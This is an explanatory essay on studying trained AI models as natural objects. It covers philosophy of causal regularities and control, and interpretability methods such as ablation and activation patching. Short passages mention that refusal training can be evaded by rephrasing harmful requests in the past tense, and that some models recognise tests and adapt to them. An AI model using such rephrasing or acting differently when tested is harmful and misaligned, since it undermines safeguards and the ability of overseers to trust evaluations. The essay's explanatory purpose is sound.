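# Studying AI systems as a natural science, and whether partial regularities give control over models nobody fully understands

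## What does it mean to study a trained AI system as a natural object?

Supporters of the natural-science approach to artificial intelligence (AI) want researchers to study a finished AI model much as biologists study an organism or physicists study a material. Researchers would observe what the model does, interfere with its parts, and look for rules that hold often enough to be useful. Developers now write a procedure that generates a model, and the procedure, running on its own, determines what the model contains. Supporters therefore think the approach makes sense even though AI models, unlike bacteria or the weather, are made by people.

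### How training produces a model

Chatbots, image generators and most other current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a large calculation built from many copies of a small one, each performed by a unit called a neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a separate number called a weight, adds up the products and outputs the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. This output is the neuron's activation. For example, inputs 2 and 3 with weights 0.5 and −0.2 give an activation of 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Activations depend on the network's input, while the weights stay the same after training. Networks in use have millions of weights, and the largest have trillions.

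A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, takes in text converted into numbers and outputs a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. A separate program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Training is the search for weights that make such outputs good. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list its four ingredients: an architecture (the arrangement of neurons and layers), a set of data, a task that defines how to score the output, and a learning rule. The score is the loss, a measure of prediction error. The weights begin as random numbers, so the first outputs are worthless. The learning rule then corrects all the weights at once, in its simplest form by

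new weights = old weights − η × ∇L

Here ∇L, the gradient, gives the rate at which the loss L would rise as each weight increased, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Suppose the neuron above should have output 1. If the loss is the squared error, it is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. The gradient is −2.4 for the first weight and −3.6 for the second, so with η = 0.01 the weights become 0.524 and −0.164. For the same inputs, the neuron now outputs 0.556, and the loss drops to about 0.20. Training a language model repeats this kind of correction many times over a vast collection of text. Companies then train the model further, on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions.

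No one decides how the model should do its work, whereas a character in a video game speaks a line because a programmer put it there. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, drew this contrast in April 2025, quoting his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". He compared them to a plant or a bacterial colony, where the grower sets the conditions and the organism's structure emerges from them. Developers have more control over the conditions than a gardener does, since they select the training data and write the learning rule, but they find out what the weights are only after training.

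### Why a readable model can still be opaque

Anyone who has a trained model's weights can read every one of them and recompute every activation for any input, but may still not know what algorithm the model uses or what that algorithm is for. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies to neural networks the three levels of description that the vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982. The implementation level is the physical working of the machine, here the multiplications and additions on computer chips. The algorithmic level is the sequence of steps and the way the machine represents what it works on. The computational level is the goal of the calculation and the reason the strategy suits it. A programmer writing ordinary software starts from the goal, writes the algorithm, and leaves the implementation to a compiler,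 whereas training produces only an implementation.

Researchers therefore know almost everything about a model's arithmetic but little about the reasons for its outputs. For example, if a model marks a contract as invalid, they can list its activations correctly, but the list won't tell a lawyer why the model did so. The model may have detected a missing signature, or it may have responded to a typeface that was common among invalid contracts in its training data. Both explanations fit this contract, but they give opposite predictions for a properly signed contract in the same typeface.

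People often call trained AI systems black boxes, but Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, distinguishes two conditions that the phrase covers. Someone who uses a commercial model over the internet has limited access and sees only the text going in and out, whereas someone with the weights can look at everything and still not understand the model. The second condition is the kind of opacity that matters for a science of AI. Simon and colleagues prefer the word "complexity" to "opacity", since nothing about the learning process is hidden, but they too hold that the interactions among weights, data and learning rule are too numerous and entangled for anyone to work out the model's behaviour from the numbers.

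Medicine and neuroscience also work with incomplete accounts of their subjects, so incompleteness alone does not make AI unusual. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen (2026) of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind argues that AI differs because its behaviour is harder to assign to a level of explanation. A biologist can usually assign a question to a level, such as the molecule or the cell. In deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), Nguyen finds it often unclear whether a behaviour comes from individual neurons, interactions between layers, the training data or the course of training. The extent of the problem is disputed. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page of the company's research on model internals, says of AI models that "nobody really knows how they work internally", while Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already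 Clean* (October 2026) maintains that researchers can now understand most individual neurons even in very large models.

### An "ersatz natural science"

In a 2022 essay in Communications of the ACM, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, discussed how large trained models affect the methods of AI research. He describes AI as having always stood between engineering, which designs systems for specific functions, and science, which looks for regularities in things that occur naturally. Large trained models have changed that balance because their makers do not know how a model does what it does, and often do not know what it can do.

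In the spring of 2022, some researchers thought the image generator DALL-E had developed a secret language, others found that the language model GPT-3 answered reasoning questions better when the prompt included "Let's think step by step", and Google's PaLM seemed able to explain jokes. Engineers do not normally discover abilities in their own products that they didn't design. Kambhampati remarks that civil engineers don't build a bridge to withstand a hurricane and then celebrate finding that it can do something unrelated.

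From this Kambhampati concludes that the study of such models is turning into "a kind of natural science, even if an ersatz one". Researchers observe what a model seems capable of, switch off parts of it to see what changes, and collect rules of thumb for getting good performance. The science is ersatz because the models are manufactured and kept in the laboratory, where researchers can intervene on them far more precisely than on a creature in the wild. Still, Kambhampati expects it to yield only enough knowledge to adjust a system's behaviour a little, as medicine does with the body.

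Studying a trained model as a natural object means giving up an old ideal of computer science, the program that is "correct by construction". A programmer who writes a sorting routine can prove that it will sort every list, including those nobody will ever try. A trained model has no such proof. It was rewarded for being right, roughly as an owner trains a dog, and Kambhampati doubts that large models will ever support provable guarantees of accuracy, transparency or fairness. He recalls a 2003 lecture in which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport warned that if computing came to belong to biology instead of logic, it would lead to a world of homeopathy and faith healing. Lamport was mostly worried about programs written by hand. Kambhampati concedes that humans cannot prove their own correctness either, but societies discipline them with fines, censure and jail, and it is unclear what the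 equivalent for a model would be.

This loss is real but not total. Nguyen points out that engineers can sometimes certify that small disturbances of an input will not change a network's answer, and that proof assistants (programs that check a formal proof step by step) can validate a model's output even if the model itself remains opaque. But such methods either do not scale easily to modern networks or require an exact statement of what counts as correct. A mathematical theorem provides that statement, but goals such as "give sound medical advice" and "do not mislead the user" do not, so developers rely on testing for those. Nguyen observes that in most engineering, testing confirms that a product behaves as an established theory implies. In AI, testing takes the place of the theory, so Kambhampati's worry still applies to most of what people use language models to do.

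### The "strange science"

Kola Ayonrinde, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Louis Jaburi call interpretability, the attempt to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs, "the strange science" because it is a natural science whose objects are both artificial and formal. Natural sciences such as physics and biology test hypotheses about physical things by experiment, while formal sciences such as algebra deduce theorems about abstract structures from axioms. A neural network is an abstract structure, a fully specified mathematical function that always returns the same output for the same input. Interpretability researchers nevertheless study networks by observation, conjecture and refutation rather than by proof.

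Interpretability researchers start with the complete equation for a network, with all its billions of terms, and run experiments to find out what it does. This reverses the usual order in physics, where researchers observe a falling body and then look for the equation. Interpretability researchers also have to infer things they cannot observe directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that the quantities that matter in a network's calculation, called features, generally do not correspond to single neurons or weights, and compare them to the subatomic particles that physicists had to infer.

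Their account also gives a usable standard for understanding something. An explanation must be shorter than what it explains and still let a person predict new cases. For example, one formula and a starting position can replace a table of a pendulum's positions. A complete list of a model's weights reproduces its behaviour perfectly, but it fails this standard because it compresses nothing for a human reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that a short, intelligible explanation exists for those algorithms in a network that carry over to new data, and they call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It is a conjecture, and they acknowledge that their kind of interpretability cannot succeed without it. They allow that networks may also contain memorised answers and loose collections of faulty shortcuts, which may have no such explanation.

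On this view, how good an explanation has to be depends on its purpose. A coarse explanation may be enough to monitor a model or steer its behaviour, but a guarantee about a safety-critical system would require much more precision. An explanation of a network alone can also miss behaviour that arises when a product, such as a chatbot, combines it with search tools, stored instructions and other networks.

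The idea that computing is partly experimental is much older than deep learning. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), the printed version of their Turing Award lecture, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon called computer science an empirical discipline and each new machine or program an experiment that "poses a question to nature". Because programs are designed, they wrote, nobody needs to build a hundred copies of a theorem-proving program to learn why it fails. A few runs and a look at the code will show the flaw. Researchers can also look inside a trained model, but that is not enough to establish why it fails.

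### Models compared with organisms and physical systems

AI models are unusually easy to measure. Simon and colleagues note that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and loss value during training and knows in advance the rule governing how they change, whereas other sciences must infer their equations of motion from data. No biologist can measure a living brain this completely. But exact measurement alone does not produce understanding. Henry mentions the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose 302 nerve cells researchers had fully mapped by the 1980s and whose wiring they still argue about. Also, only people who hold the weights can make these measurements, and for many commercial models that means the company's own staff.

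Experiments on a trained AI system are also easy to repeat. A researcher can run one model on the same input a thousand times from an identical starting state, which is impossible with a mouse because it remembers earlier trials. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call experiments on networks "perfectly reproducible", which is nearly true when the weights are fixed. The claims people base on these experiments are less reproducible. Nguyen distinguishes between getting similar numbers when someone reimplements a method and reaching similar conclusions when the set-up varies. AI research often has trouble with both. Different implementations of the same learning algorithm can perform quite differently, and rankings of rival methods tend to change with the experimental settings.

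Researchers can intervene on a trained AI system more freely than on the objects of any laboratory science. They can change a single activation at any point in the calculation, by any amount, then restore it and try another. A surgeon cannot put brain tissue back after removing it, and an astronomer cannot move a star. This freedom makes hypotheses about cause and effect easy to test, but researchers still have to work out which of billions of possible changes are worth making and what else each change will disturb.

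AI models are less permanent objects of study than organisms or matter. A geneticist can spend a career on one species of fruit fly, and an electron measured today has the same charge as one measured in 1910. AI companies replace their leading models every few months, and each replacement has entirely new weights. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in the conference paper *Position* that most studies of internal mechanisms examine a single model. When researchers find a mechanism in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, they typically do not know whether GPT-2 Medium has it too, or whether it would reappear if they retrained GPT-2 Small from different random starting weights. Tigges and colleagues (2024) compared models across sizes and stages of training and found that the broad mechanisms persisted, while the components that carried them out changed.

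Researchers have offered two compatible replies to this difficulty. Biderman and colleagues regard a finished model as a snapshot of a process and would study the process instead, because an account of it would apply to every model it produces. Simon and colleagues look for what different models share. In one of their examples, image generators with quite different architectures turned the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. They also cite evidence that the internal representations of separately trained networks grow more alike as the networks improve, though they add that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity. If models share a lot, their turnover matters little because findings about one will help explain the next; otherwise, researchers will be describing models that are out of use by the time the description is published. For now, the evidence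 is mixed, so each finding needs its own check.

### Whether a science is possible, and whether it gives control

Two questions run through everything that follows, and an answer to one does not settle the other.

One question is whether a science of trained models is possible. Simon and colleagues are confident that it is. They expect it to have a mathematical branch, like physics, that describes training, and a branch like biology that describes the mechanisms inside finished models. Biderman and colleagues think the field is still far from a scientific theory. Neither group requires laws without exceptions. Newell and Simon counted the germ theory of disease among the great scientific laws, even though many diseases are not caused by germs, because physicians learned from it what kind of cause to look for.

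The other question is whether the partial results of such a science give control, meaning the ability to change a model's behaviour in a chosen direction and keep it within limits, including in cases that nobody has tested. Knowledge and control don't always go together. Astronomers have predicted eclipses for centuries without being able to change them, and developers change models' behaviour every day with little idea of what happens inside. When OpenAI's DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company quietly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' requests. The pictures became more varied, but the model kept its bias, as Biderman and colleagues observe. They also cite experiments in which models that had learned to refuse harmful requests complied when someone rephrased the request in the past tense. In both cases the developers had changed the behaviour they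 were looking at, but to know how far such a change will hold, they would need a rule connecting what they altered to what the model does, and some idea of where that rule stops applying.

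## What is a partial regularity, and when does knowing one give control?

A partial regularity is a pattern that holds over a limited range of models, inputs or conditions, with exceptions. Most of what researchers know about trained AI models takes this form, as does most knowledge in biology, medicine and economics. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about how people can use such knowledge to explain or control anything. One influential answer is that they can, provided the pattern still holds when someone deliberately changes one of the things it relates, though many reliable patterns break down under such a change.

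### Laws and rules with limits

Philosophers traditionally reserved the word "law" for a generalisation that has no exceptions and could not have had any. Sandra Mitchell (1997), in *Pragmatic Laws*, illustrates this with two spheres. No sphere of enriched uranium has measured more than 100 metres across, and neither has any sphere of gold. Only the fact about uranium reflects a law, because that much uranium would explode, whereas nobody happens to have made a gold sphere that large.

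Few generalisations in biology are laws in this sense. According to Mendel's law of segregation, half of an organism's sex cells carry one member of each gene pair and half carry the other. But some genes get into more than half of the sex cells, and the fifty-fifty pattern is itself a product of evolution, which could have gone differently. Mitchell would therefore ask how far people can rely on a rule, rather than whether it is a law. She grades rules by how stable their conditions are and how strictly those conditions determine the outcome. On this view, physics and biology differ in degree. Fourier's law of heat conduction also depends on the universe not having settled to one uniform temperature, but that condition has held since shortly after the Big Bang and is very unlikely to change.

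How good a rule has to be depends on its purpose. In Mitchell's example, knowing roughly how a chemical relates to insect deaths may be enough to kill pests, but making bees more fertile may require knowing the detailed mechanisms. Anyone who uses a limited rule also has to know its limits, and Mitchell points out that they can learn these only from the conditions under which the rule has worked before. This is a problem for AI developers, because people will use their models in ways nobody has tried.

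Nancy Cartwright (1999), in *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, doubts that even physics has unconditional laws. On her account, a regularity appears only when parts with stable capacities sit in a fixed arrangement, in a stable setting, with nothing interfering. She calls this a nomological machine. For example, the Sun and a single planet form one, and the planet follows a perfect ellipse only if no other large body pulls on it.

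When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers suspected an unseen planet and found Neptune. The physicist Richard Feynman cited this as a case of one correct law leading to further discoveries. Cartwright thinks the episode shows that astronomers had misdescribed the machine, because an extra body was disturbing it. On either view, nobody could have worked out the path of Uranus from the law of gravity without knowing what else was nearby.

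Cartwright writes elsewhere that imperfectly shielded machines produce "shaky regularities". A trained model is well shielded in the laboratory, where its weights stay the same and the researcher chooses its inputs. In public use, people can type anything, so a pattern that held reliably in the laboratory may become less reliable.

She also warns against inferring what a whole system will do from what one part tends to do. Two electrons repel each other, but in an apparatus with a suitable magnetic field and chamber, the repulsion can leave them closer together than they started. A tax on a product normally raises its price, but in 1932 the economist Harold Hotelling described a model economy in which a tax can lower it. Likewise, someone who finds a part of a network that promotes refusals cannot assume that strengthening it will always produce more refusals.

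### Three uses of a regularity

People use regularities to predict averages, to predict single cases and to control things, and each use generally demands more than the one before. If the mix of prompts stays similar, a rough rule can predict what share of next month's prompts a chatbot will refuse, because mistakes about individual prompts can cancel out. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, training data or computing budget, also predict averages.

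Predicting a single case means saying whether the model will refuse a particular prompt. Errors no longer cancel out, and a rule that is right nine times in ten will mislead its user on about one prompt in ten. Control means changing one thing to change another. A rule used for control has to remain true after the change, but the data that suggested it may include no case where anyone made such a change.

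A partial regularity can give control without predicting individual cases. A drug that raises the recovery rate from 40% to 60% gives doctors some control over how many patients recover, even if they cannot predict which ones will. Control on average is very useful in medicine, but less useful to a developer whose model must not do something even once in a million conversations.

### Seeing a formal tone and forcing one

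An invented example shows how a good rule for prediction can be useless for control. Suppose that half of all prompts to a chatbot are harmful and that the model refuses exactly those. Suppose also that its tone is formal in 90% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless ones. For 1,000 prompts, the numbers of replies are:

| | Formal tone | Informal tone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt (model refuses) | 450 | 50 | 500 |
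| Harmless prompt (model answers) | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Of the 500 formal replies, 450 are refusals, so a formal reply has a 90% chance of being a refusal. Suppose a developer who wants more refusals forces every reply to be formal. The refusal rate stays at 50%, because the model still refuses the 500 harmful prompts and answers the 500 harmless ones, only in more formal language.

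Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, marks this difference with notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who writes "do" for a value that someone sets instead of merely observing it:

P(refusal | formal) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9

P(refusal | do(formal)) = (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.5

In the upper line, 0.45 is the share of all prompts that are harmful and get a formal reply, and 0.05 is the share that are harmless and get one. In the lower line, half of all prompts are harmful and half are harmless, and the refusal rate is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, whatever the tone.

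Tone and refusal go together here because both depend on whether the prompt is harmful. The philosopher James Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, gives an example with the same structure. A fall in air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings a storm, so the reading predicts the storm. If someone picked "high" or "low" at random and nailed the dial there, storms would come as before, but the reading would no longer predict them.

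Nailing the dial is what Woodward calls an intervention. Under his conditions, an experimenter testing whether X affects Y must change X by a means that does not affect Y by another route and is not correlated with other causes of Y. A drug trial fails the first condition if patients learn they are getting the drug and improve because they feel hopeful. It fails the second if healthier patients are more likely to get the drug.

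Experiments on chatbots can go wrong in the same ways. A developer might tell the model to write formally, like a compliance officer, and see refusals rise. The rise could be due entirely to the mention of compliance, not the formal tone. A cleaner experiment would choose the tone at random for each prompt and keep everything else the same, which is hard in a model nobody fully understands.

A regularity is invariant under intervention if it still holds after at least some interventions on the things it relates. Its domain of invariance, in Woodward's term, is the range of changes under which it still holds. In the example, the rule that the model refuses harmful prompts is invariant because if someone rewrites a request for a bomb recipe as a request for a cake recipe, the model answers instead of refusing. The rule linking tone to refusal does not hold under any intervention on the tone.

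### Why stability is not enough

Repeated confirmation cannot show that a rule is invariant. Tone and refusal might go together in twenty languages and a hundred models even if changing the tone had no effect on refusal. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, raises this objection to Mitchell's idea of grading rules by their stability across space and time. His example is the cosmic background radiation, which is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero throughout space. Few regularities are more stable, yet changing the radiation in one region would not change it in any other, because the radiation in every region results from conditions just after the Big Bang.

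On Woodward's account, patterns that survive no interventions give no control, however widespread they are. Patterns that survive some interventions differ in how wide a range they survive, and the fundamental laws of physics survive among the widest ranges. In *Laws*, Woodward (2018) defines laws of nature as generalisations that remain invariant under various sorts of changes.

Woodward's objection is convincing where the aim is control, though Mitchell's scale is still useful for prediction. The objection also implies that a rule can give control even if it holds for few systems or conditions. Woodward notes that a rule about how one kind of nerve circuit responds to stimulation can be causal even if few other organisms have that circuit. So a researcher who finds a mechanism in a single language model may be able to use it to change that model, whether or not any other model has it. The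 finding may lose its practical value when the company replaces the model, but it can be sound until then.

### How an invariant rule can still fail

A rule that survives some interventions may not survive others. Woodward's example is a spring that obeys a version of Hooke's law,

F = −kX

where X is how far someone has stretched the spring, F is the force with which it pulls back, and k is its stiffness. The minus sign means that the force acts against the stretch. If k is 100 newtons per metre, the spring pulls back with 5 newtons at 5 centimetres and 10 newtons at 10 centimetres, so anyone can set the force by choosing the length. A large enough stretch will deform or break the spring, and the rule will fail. Extreme temperatures can also make it fail, although temperature does not appear in the formula.

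With AI models, the corresponding danger is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs on which someone found a rule and those on which they use it. Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes. Suppose that 5% of prompts to the chatbot are harmful, instead of 50%. Out of 1,000 prompts, 45 harmful ones and 95 harmless ones now get a formal reply, so only 32% of formal replies (45 out of 140) are refusals. The causal rule still holds, because the model itself has not changed and refuses every harmful prompt.

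The causal rule can also fail under a different shift. Suppose all the harmful prompts in the developer's tests were direct requests in the present tense, and the model had learned to react to that wording. Whenever the developer swapped a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse, the model's response changed as expected, so the rule passed the intervention test. After release, 40% of harmful prompts are questions about how people did such things in the past, and the model answers them. It now refuses only 60% of harmful prompts. The developer's experiments were sound for the prompts they covered, but they did not show where the rule would stop working.

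Real networks often rely on cues of this sort. Freeborn cites Geirhos and colleagues (2020) on shortcut learning, in which a network learns a feature, such as the background of a photograph, that goes with the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. Freeborn also cites a simpler case, in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network, using only even numbers, to return whatever number it received. It worked for other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones, because it had learned something narrower than the rule that applied to both.

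### Control before theory

People have often controlled things they could not explain. In *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, the blogger elsiejang1 points out that steam engines came before thermodynamics, vaccines before germ theory and selective breeding before Mendelian genetics, and concludes that AI's lack of theory is "not necessarily a scandal". The examples are accurate, but we can't tell from a list of successes how often practice without theory works. Doctors, for example, bled their patients for some two thousand years and mostly harmed them. A better test is to ask what the successful cases had that bloodletting lacked.

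One advantage sheep breeders and engine builders had was many trials, so no single attempt had to succeed. Breeders had new lambs every year and could breed from the best. Engine builders put up hundreds of steam engines during the eighteenth century and could compare how much coal each burned for the water it pumped.

Doctors also had plenty of trials, but they could not easily see their failures. Many people recover from a fever whatever the treatment, and until the nineteenth century few doctors systematically compared patients who had lost blood with patients who had not. A burst boiler was impossible to miss. Smallpox was also easy to recognise, and when Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796 by exposing a vaccinated boy to the disease a few weeks later, the boy stayed healthy.

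It also helped that the subjects did not adapt to what people did to them. Steam behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present, and the smallpox virus never evolved a way around the vaccine. Other pathogens did adapt. The rule that penicillin kills bacteria was causal, but within a few years of the drug's widespread use many bacteria had evolved resistance. The influenza virus changes so quickly that manufacturers have to keep updating the vaccine.

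Breeding also shows how incomplete this kind of control can be. Breeders get more of the trait they select for, but may overlook what else they are changing. For example, chickens bred to grow fast often have trouble walking.

AI developers can run more trials than any breeder, and each trial costs little. Some AI failures are easy to notice, such as a program that crashes, but a subtly wrong medical answer may look just like a right one. The greatest worry is that models adapt to testing, since developers train new models partly on what they learned from testing old ones, and some models can recognise a test. The historical cases therefore support learning by trial and error wherever mistakes are visible and do little harm, but people disagree about whether those cases offer any reassurance about very capable AI.

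### One theory or many local ones

In *Uncontrolled* (2012), Jim Manzi questions whether every subject will eventually yield a compact theory. Physicists and chemists can draw general conclusions from a modest number of small experiments, but Manzi argues that this approach does not work in fields such as economics and sociology. He wants policymakers to run experiments continually in real settings and build up many local theories, each covering only part of the subject.

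The history of genetics offers some support for this view. Mitchell recounts how biologists once promoted the lac operon, a mechanism that switches certain genes on and off in bacteria, as an explanation of gene regulation in all organisms. They later had to add several other mechanisms, and no single mechanism or combination of mechanisms covered every organism. If AI models are like this, developers will need separate rules for different tasks and models, and will have to keep testing after release. They could still have a good deal of control, but they would have to work to establish it again in each new setting.

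One reply to this argument is that engineers built aircraft without a full theory of birds. Such a theory would be enormously complicated, since it would have to cover muscles, feathers and nerves. Engineers needed very little of it to build machines that fly faster and carry more than any bird, and that are in some respects simpler and more reliable. The complexity of birds therefore does not prove that flight has no compact theory. This is encouraging for people who hope to build a more transparent kind of AI. It is less helpful for controlling existing models, because aerodynamics helped engineers steer aircraft but gave them no new control over birds.

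Some complicated systems have simple points of control. Appetite depends on many interacting causes that nobody fully understands, yet drugs that imitate a single gut hormone produce substantial weight loss. These drugs set off a cascade of effects, and doctors do not have to manage each step. A trained model might have similar points of control, though researchers would have to find them and test how far their effects extend.

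Freeborn's work bears on how local the rules for neural networks are likely to be. He argues that trained networks often track real patterns in the world without tying them together into general principles, and calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. Part of his reasoning is mathematical. In a network whose neurons replace negative totals with zero, the possible inputs divide into many regions, and within region k the whole network reduces to a single linear formula,

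f(x) = Aₖx + bₖ

where x is the input and Aₖ and bₖ are numbers that depend on the weights and differ from region to region. The network's full behaviour is therefore a patchwork. Such a patchwork can still express a general principle, but training rewards low error, and once a collection of separate local solutions achieves that, there is little pressure to replace it with a unified one.

Freeborn tested the idea on Tycho Brahe's sixteenth-century observations of Mars. A network that learned to predict the planet's position directly from the date reproduced the observations and filled in the gaps between them, but it did not describe the orbit. In another version, Freeborn built in the assumption that planets follow ellipses. That system estimated the orbit's eccentricity, a measure of how far it departs from a circle, at 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. It could do this only because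 Freeborn had supplied much of the insight that Johannes Kepler had to work out himself.

Networks can also find a general rule on their own. Freeborn trained one to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. The network trained on 60% of the possible pairs of numbers. It quickly got nearly all of those right, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until much later in training, when it rose sharply to almost 100%. Its outputs then depended mainly on the sum, as the rule requires. This was possible because the training penalised large weights, which favours simpler solutions, and because the task had a simple rule to find. Language models, by contrast, did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb that each work for some sums, in a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues that Freeborn cites.

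If a model's abilities are a patchwork, a researcher's rule about its behaviour may hold in one patch and fail in the next, and a small change in the input may be enough to move between them. Freeborn's experiments show that training can produce either a patchwork or a general rule. They used small networks and sharply defined tasks, leaving large language models for later work, and they don't show how often training produces each in the models people use. The same chatbot may follow one general rule in some tasks, while in others researchers may need dozens of local theories to explain it, and developers cannot tell which is the case from its accuracy on familiar examples.

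## How do researchers observe and experiment on the inside of a model?

Researchers look at what happens between a model's input and output to find out whether it follows a general rule or many local ones. They record activations, change some of them and observe the result. Most of their methods have a counterpart in an older science, such as cataloguing species or breeding laboratory mice to have a disease.

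### The proposal of 2020

The call to treat neural networks as natural objects goes back to *Zoom In*, a March 2020 essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI. It compared pictures of what neurons respond to with the views through early microscopes. Microscopes contributed little to science for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The essay proposed spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons and the weights between them, when most researchers wanted a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour.

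Researchers disagreed about how to judge an explanation of a network. Some wanted a benchmark, and others wanted to test whether explanations helped users. Olah and colleagues preferred the standard of natural science, that an experiment should be able to prove a claim false. They started with small pieces because it is hard to say anything reliably true about an entire network, but someone who understands a small piece should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

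They made three claims. The first is that the basic units of a network are features, which are properties of the input that the network represents in one neuron or a combination of neurons. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which carry out identifiable computations. The third, which they called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They presented all three as speculation, and noted that the biologist Theodor Schwann had made three claims of his own about cells in 1839. Two became part of modern cell theory, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was wrong.

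### Recording what excites a neuron

Researchers can observe a neuron by running many inputs through the network and keeping those that activate it most, much as a naturalist starts by noting where a species lives and what it eats. Olah and colleagues did this with InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and found neurons that activated strongly for curves at a particular angle. But a neuron that detects wheels or bowls might activate strongly for many of the same photographs, so they also made their own images.

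They drew artificial curves and found that each neuron responded only near its own angle and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated photographs, one neuron's activation fell as the activation of the neuron for the next angle rose. They also used feature visualisation, in which a program starts with random noise and changes the image in small steps to raise a neuron's activation. Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah explains that this helps separate causes from coincidences. A neuron that is active for photographs of dogs might detect the whole head or only an eye. If the finished image shows only an eye, the neuron is probably detecting the eye.

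Such tests cannot rule out a rare second trigger. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Because of neurons like this, many researchers now look for units other than single neurons.

Unlike naturalists, people who study networks can all examine the same specimen. A neuroscientist who reads about an interesting neuron in a colleague's mouse cannot record from it, but anyone can examine InceptionV1's car detector, neuron 447 in layer 4c. There are also fewer neurons to examine. Many image networks reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, so the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct neurons by Olah's count, compared with about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain.

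### Ablation

A recording shows what a neuron responds to, but not what the rest of the network does with the response. Neurologists learned what many brain areas do from patients who had lost them. Researchers can do the same with a network by ablation, which means switching off a part to see what changes:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of inputs that produce it and a score, such as the probability that the model gives to the right answer.
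2. Run the model unchanged and record the score.
3. Run it again on the same inputs, but replace the activations of one part with a fixed value. Later layers then calculate with the replacement.
4. Compare the scores, restore the part and repeat the test with the next one.

The fixed value is usually either zero or the part's average activation over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average, because zero has no special meaning. For instance, if a neuron's activation normally lies between 5 and 7, setting it to 0 gives later layers a value outside the range they normally receive, rather than turning the neuron off.

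Ablations can have quite specific effects. Olah cites a 2020 study by Hilton and colleagues. After they ablated features in a game-playing network, it could no longer detect one kind of enemy but kept its other skills.

Ablations can also mislead, because they remove everything that a part carries. When a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations represent the landmark, but also that the text is in English and that it states a location. Removing any of these may spoil the answer, so a researcher looking for where the model retrieves facts may instead find where it registers the language. Other parts can also compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which backup parts restored about 70% of the lost effect. A part that contributed 10 points to the right answer's score would seem to contribute only 3.

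### Swapping activations between two runs

Researchers can change one piece of information and leave the rest alone by swapping activations, a technique they usually call activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs of the model:

1. Run it on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations. The model answers "Paris".
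2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the answer, "Rome".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activations of one part with those saved from the clean run.

Researchers then measure how far the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat the third run for every part they want to test. A language model gives each candidate word a score before it converts the scores into probabilities. If D is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome", then

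effect = (D patched − D corrupted) / (D clean − D corrupted)

Suppose D is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The effect is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, so this single swap restores three quarters of the difference.

This is a controlled experiment, because the two prompts differ only in the landmark. A part that registers that the prompt is in English has much the same activations in both runs, so swapping them changes little. To find that part, a researcher can pair the English prompt with an Italian one. The method also works for more abstract information. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) pairs a prompt that lists opposites (hot and cold, big and small) with one in which the pairs make no sense (house and cold, eagle and small), to look for parts that carry the relation "opposite of" rather than any particular word.

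Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" and needs both words. Restoring only the part that carries "Nobel" does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing, while corrupting that part alone spoils the answer. If a model has two parts that can each do the job, restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one does no harm. A researcher who tests in only one direction can therefore miss parts that matter.

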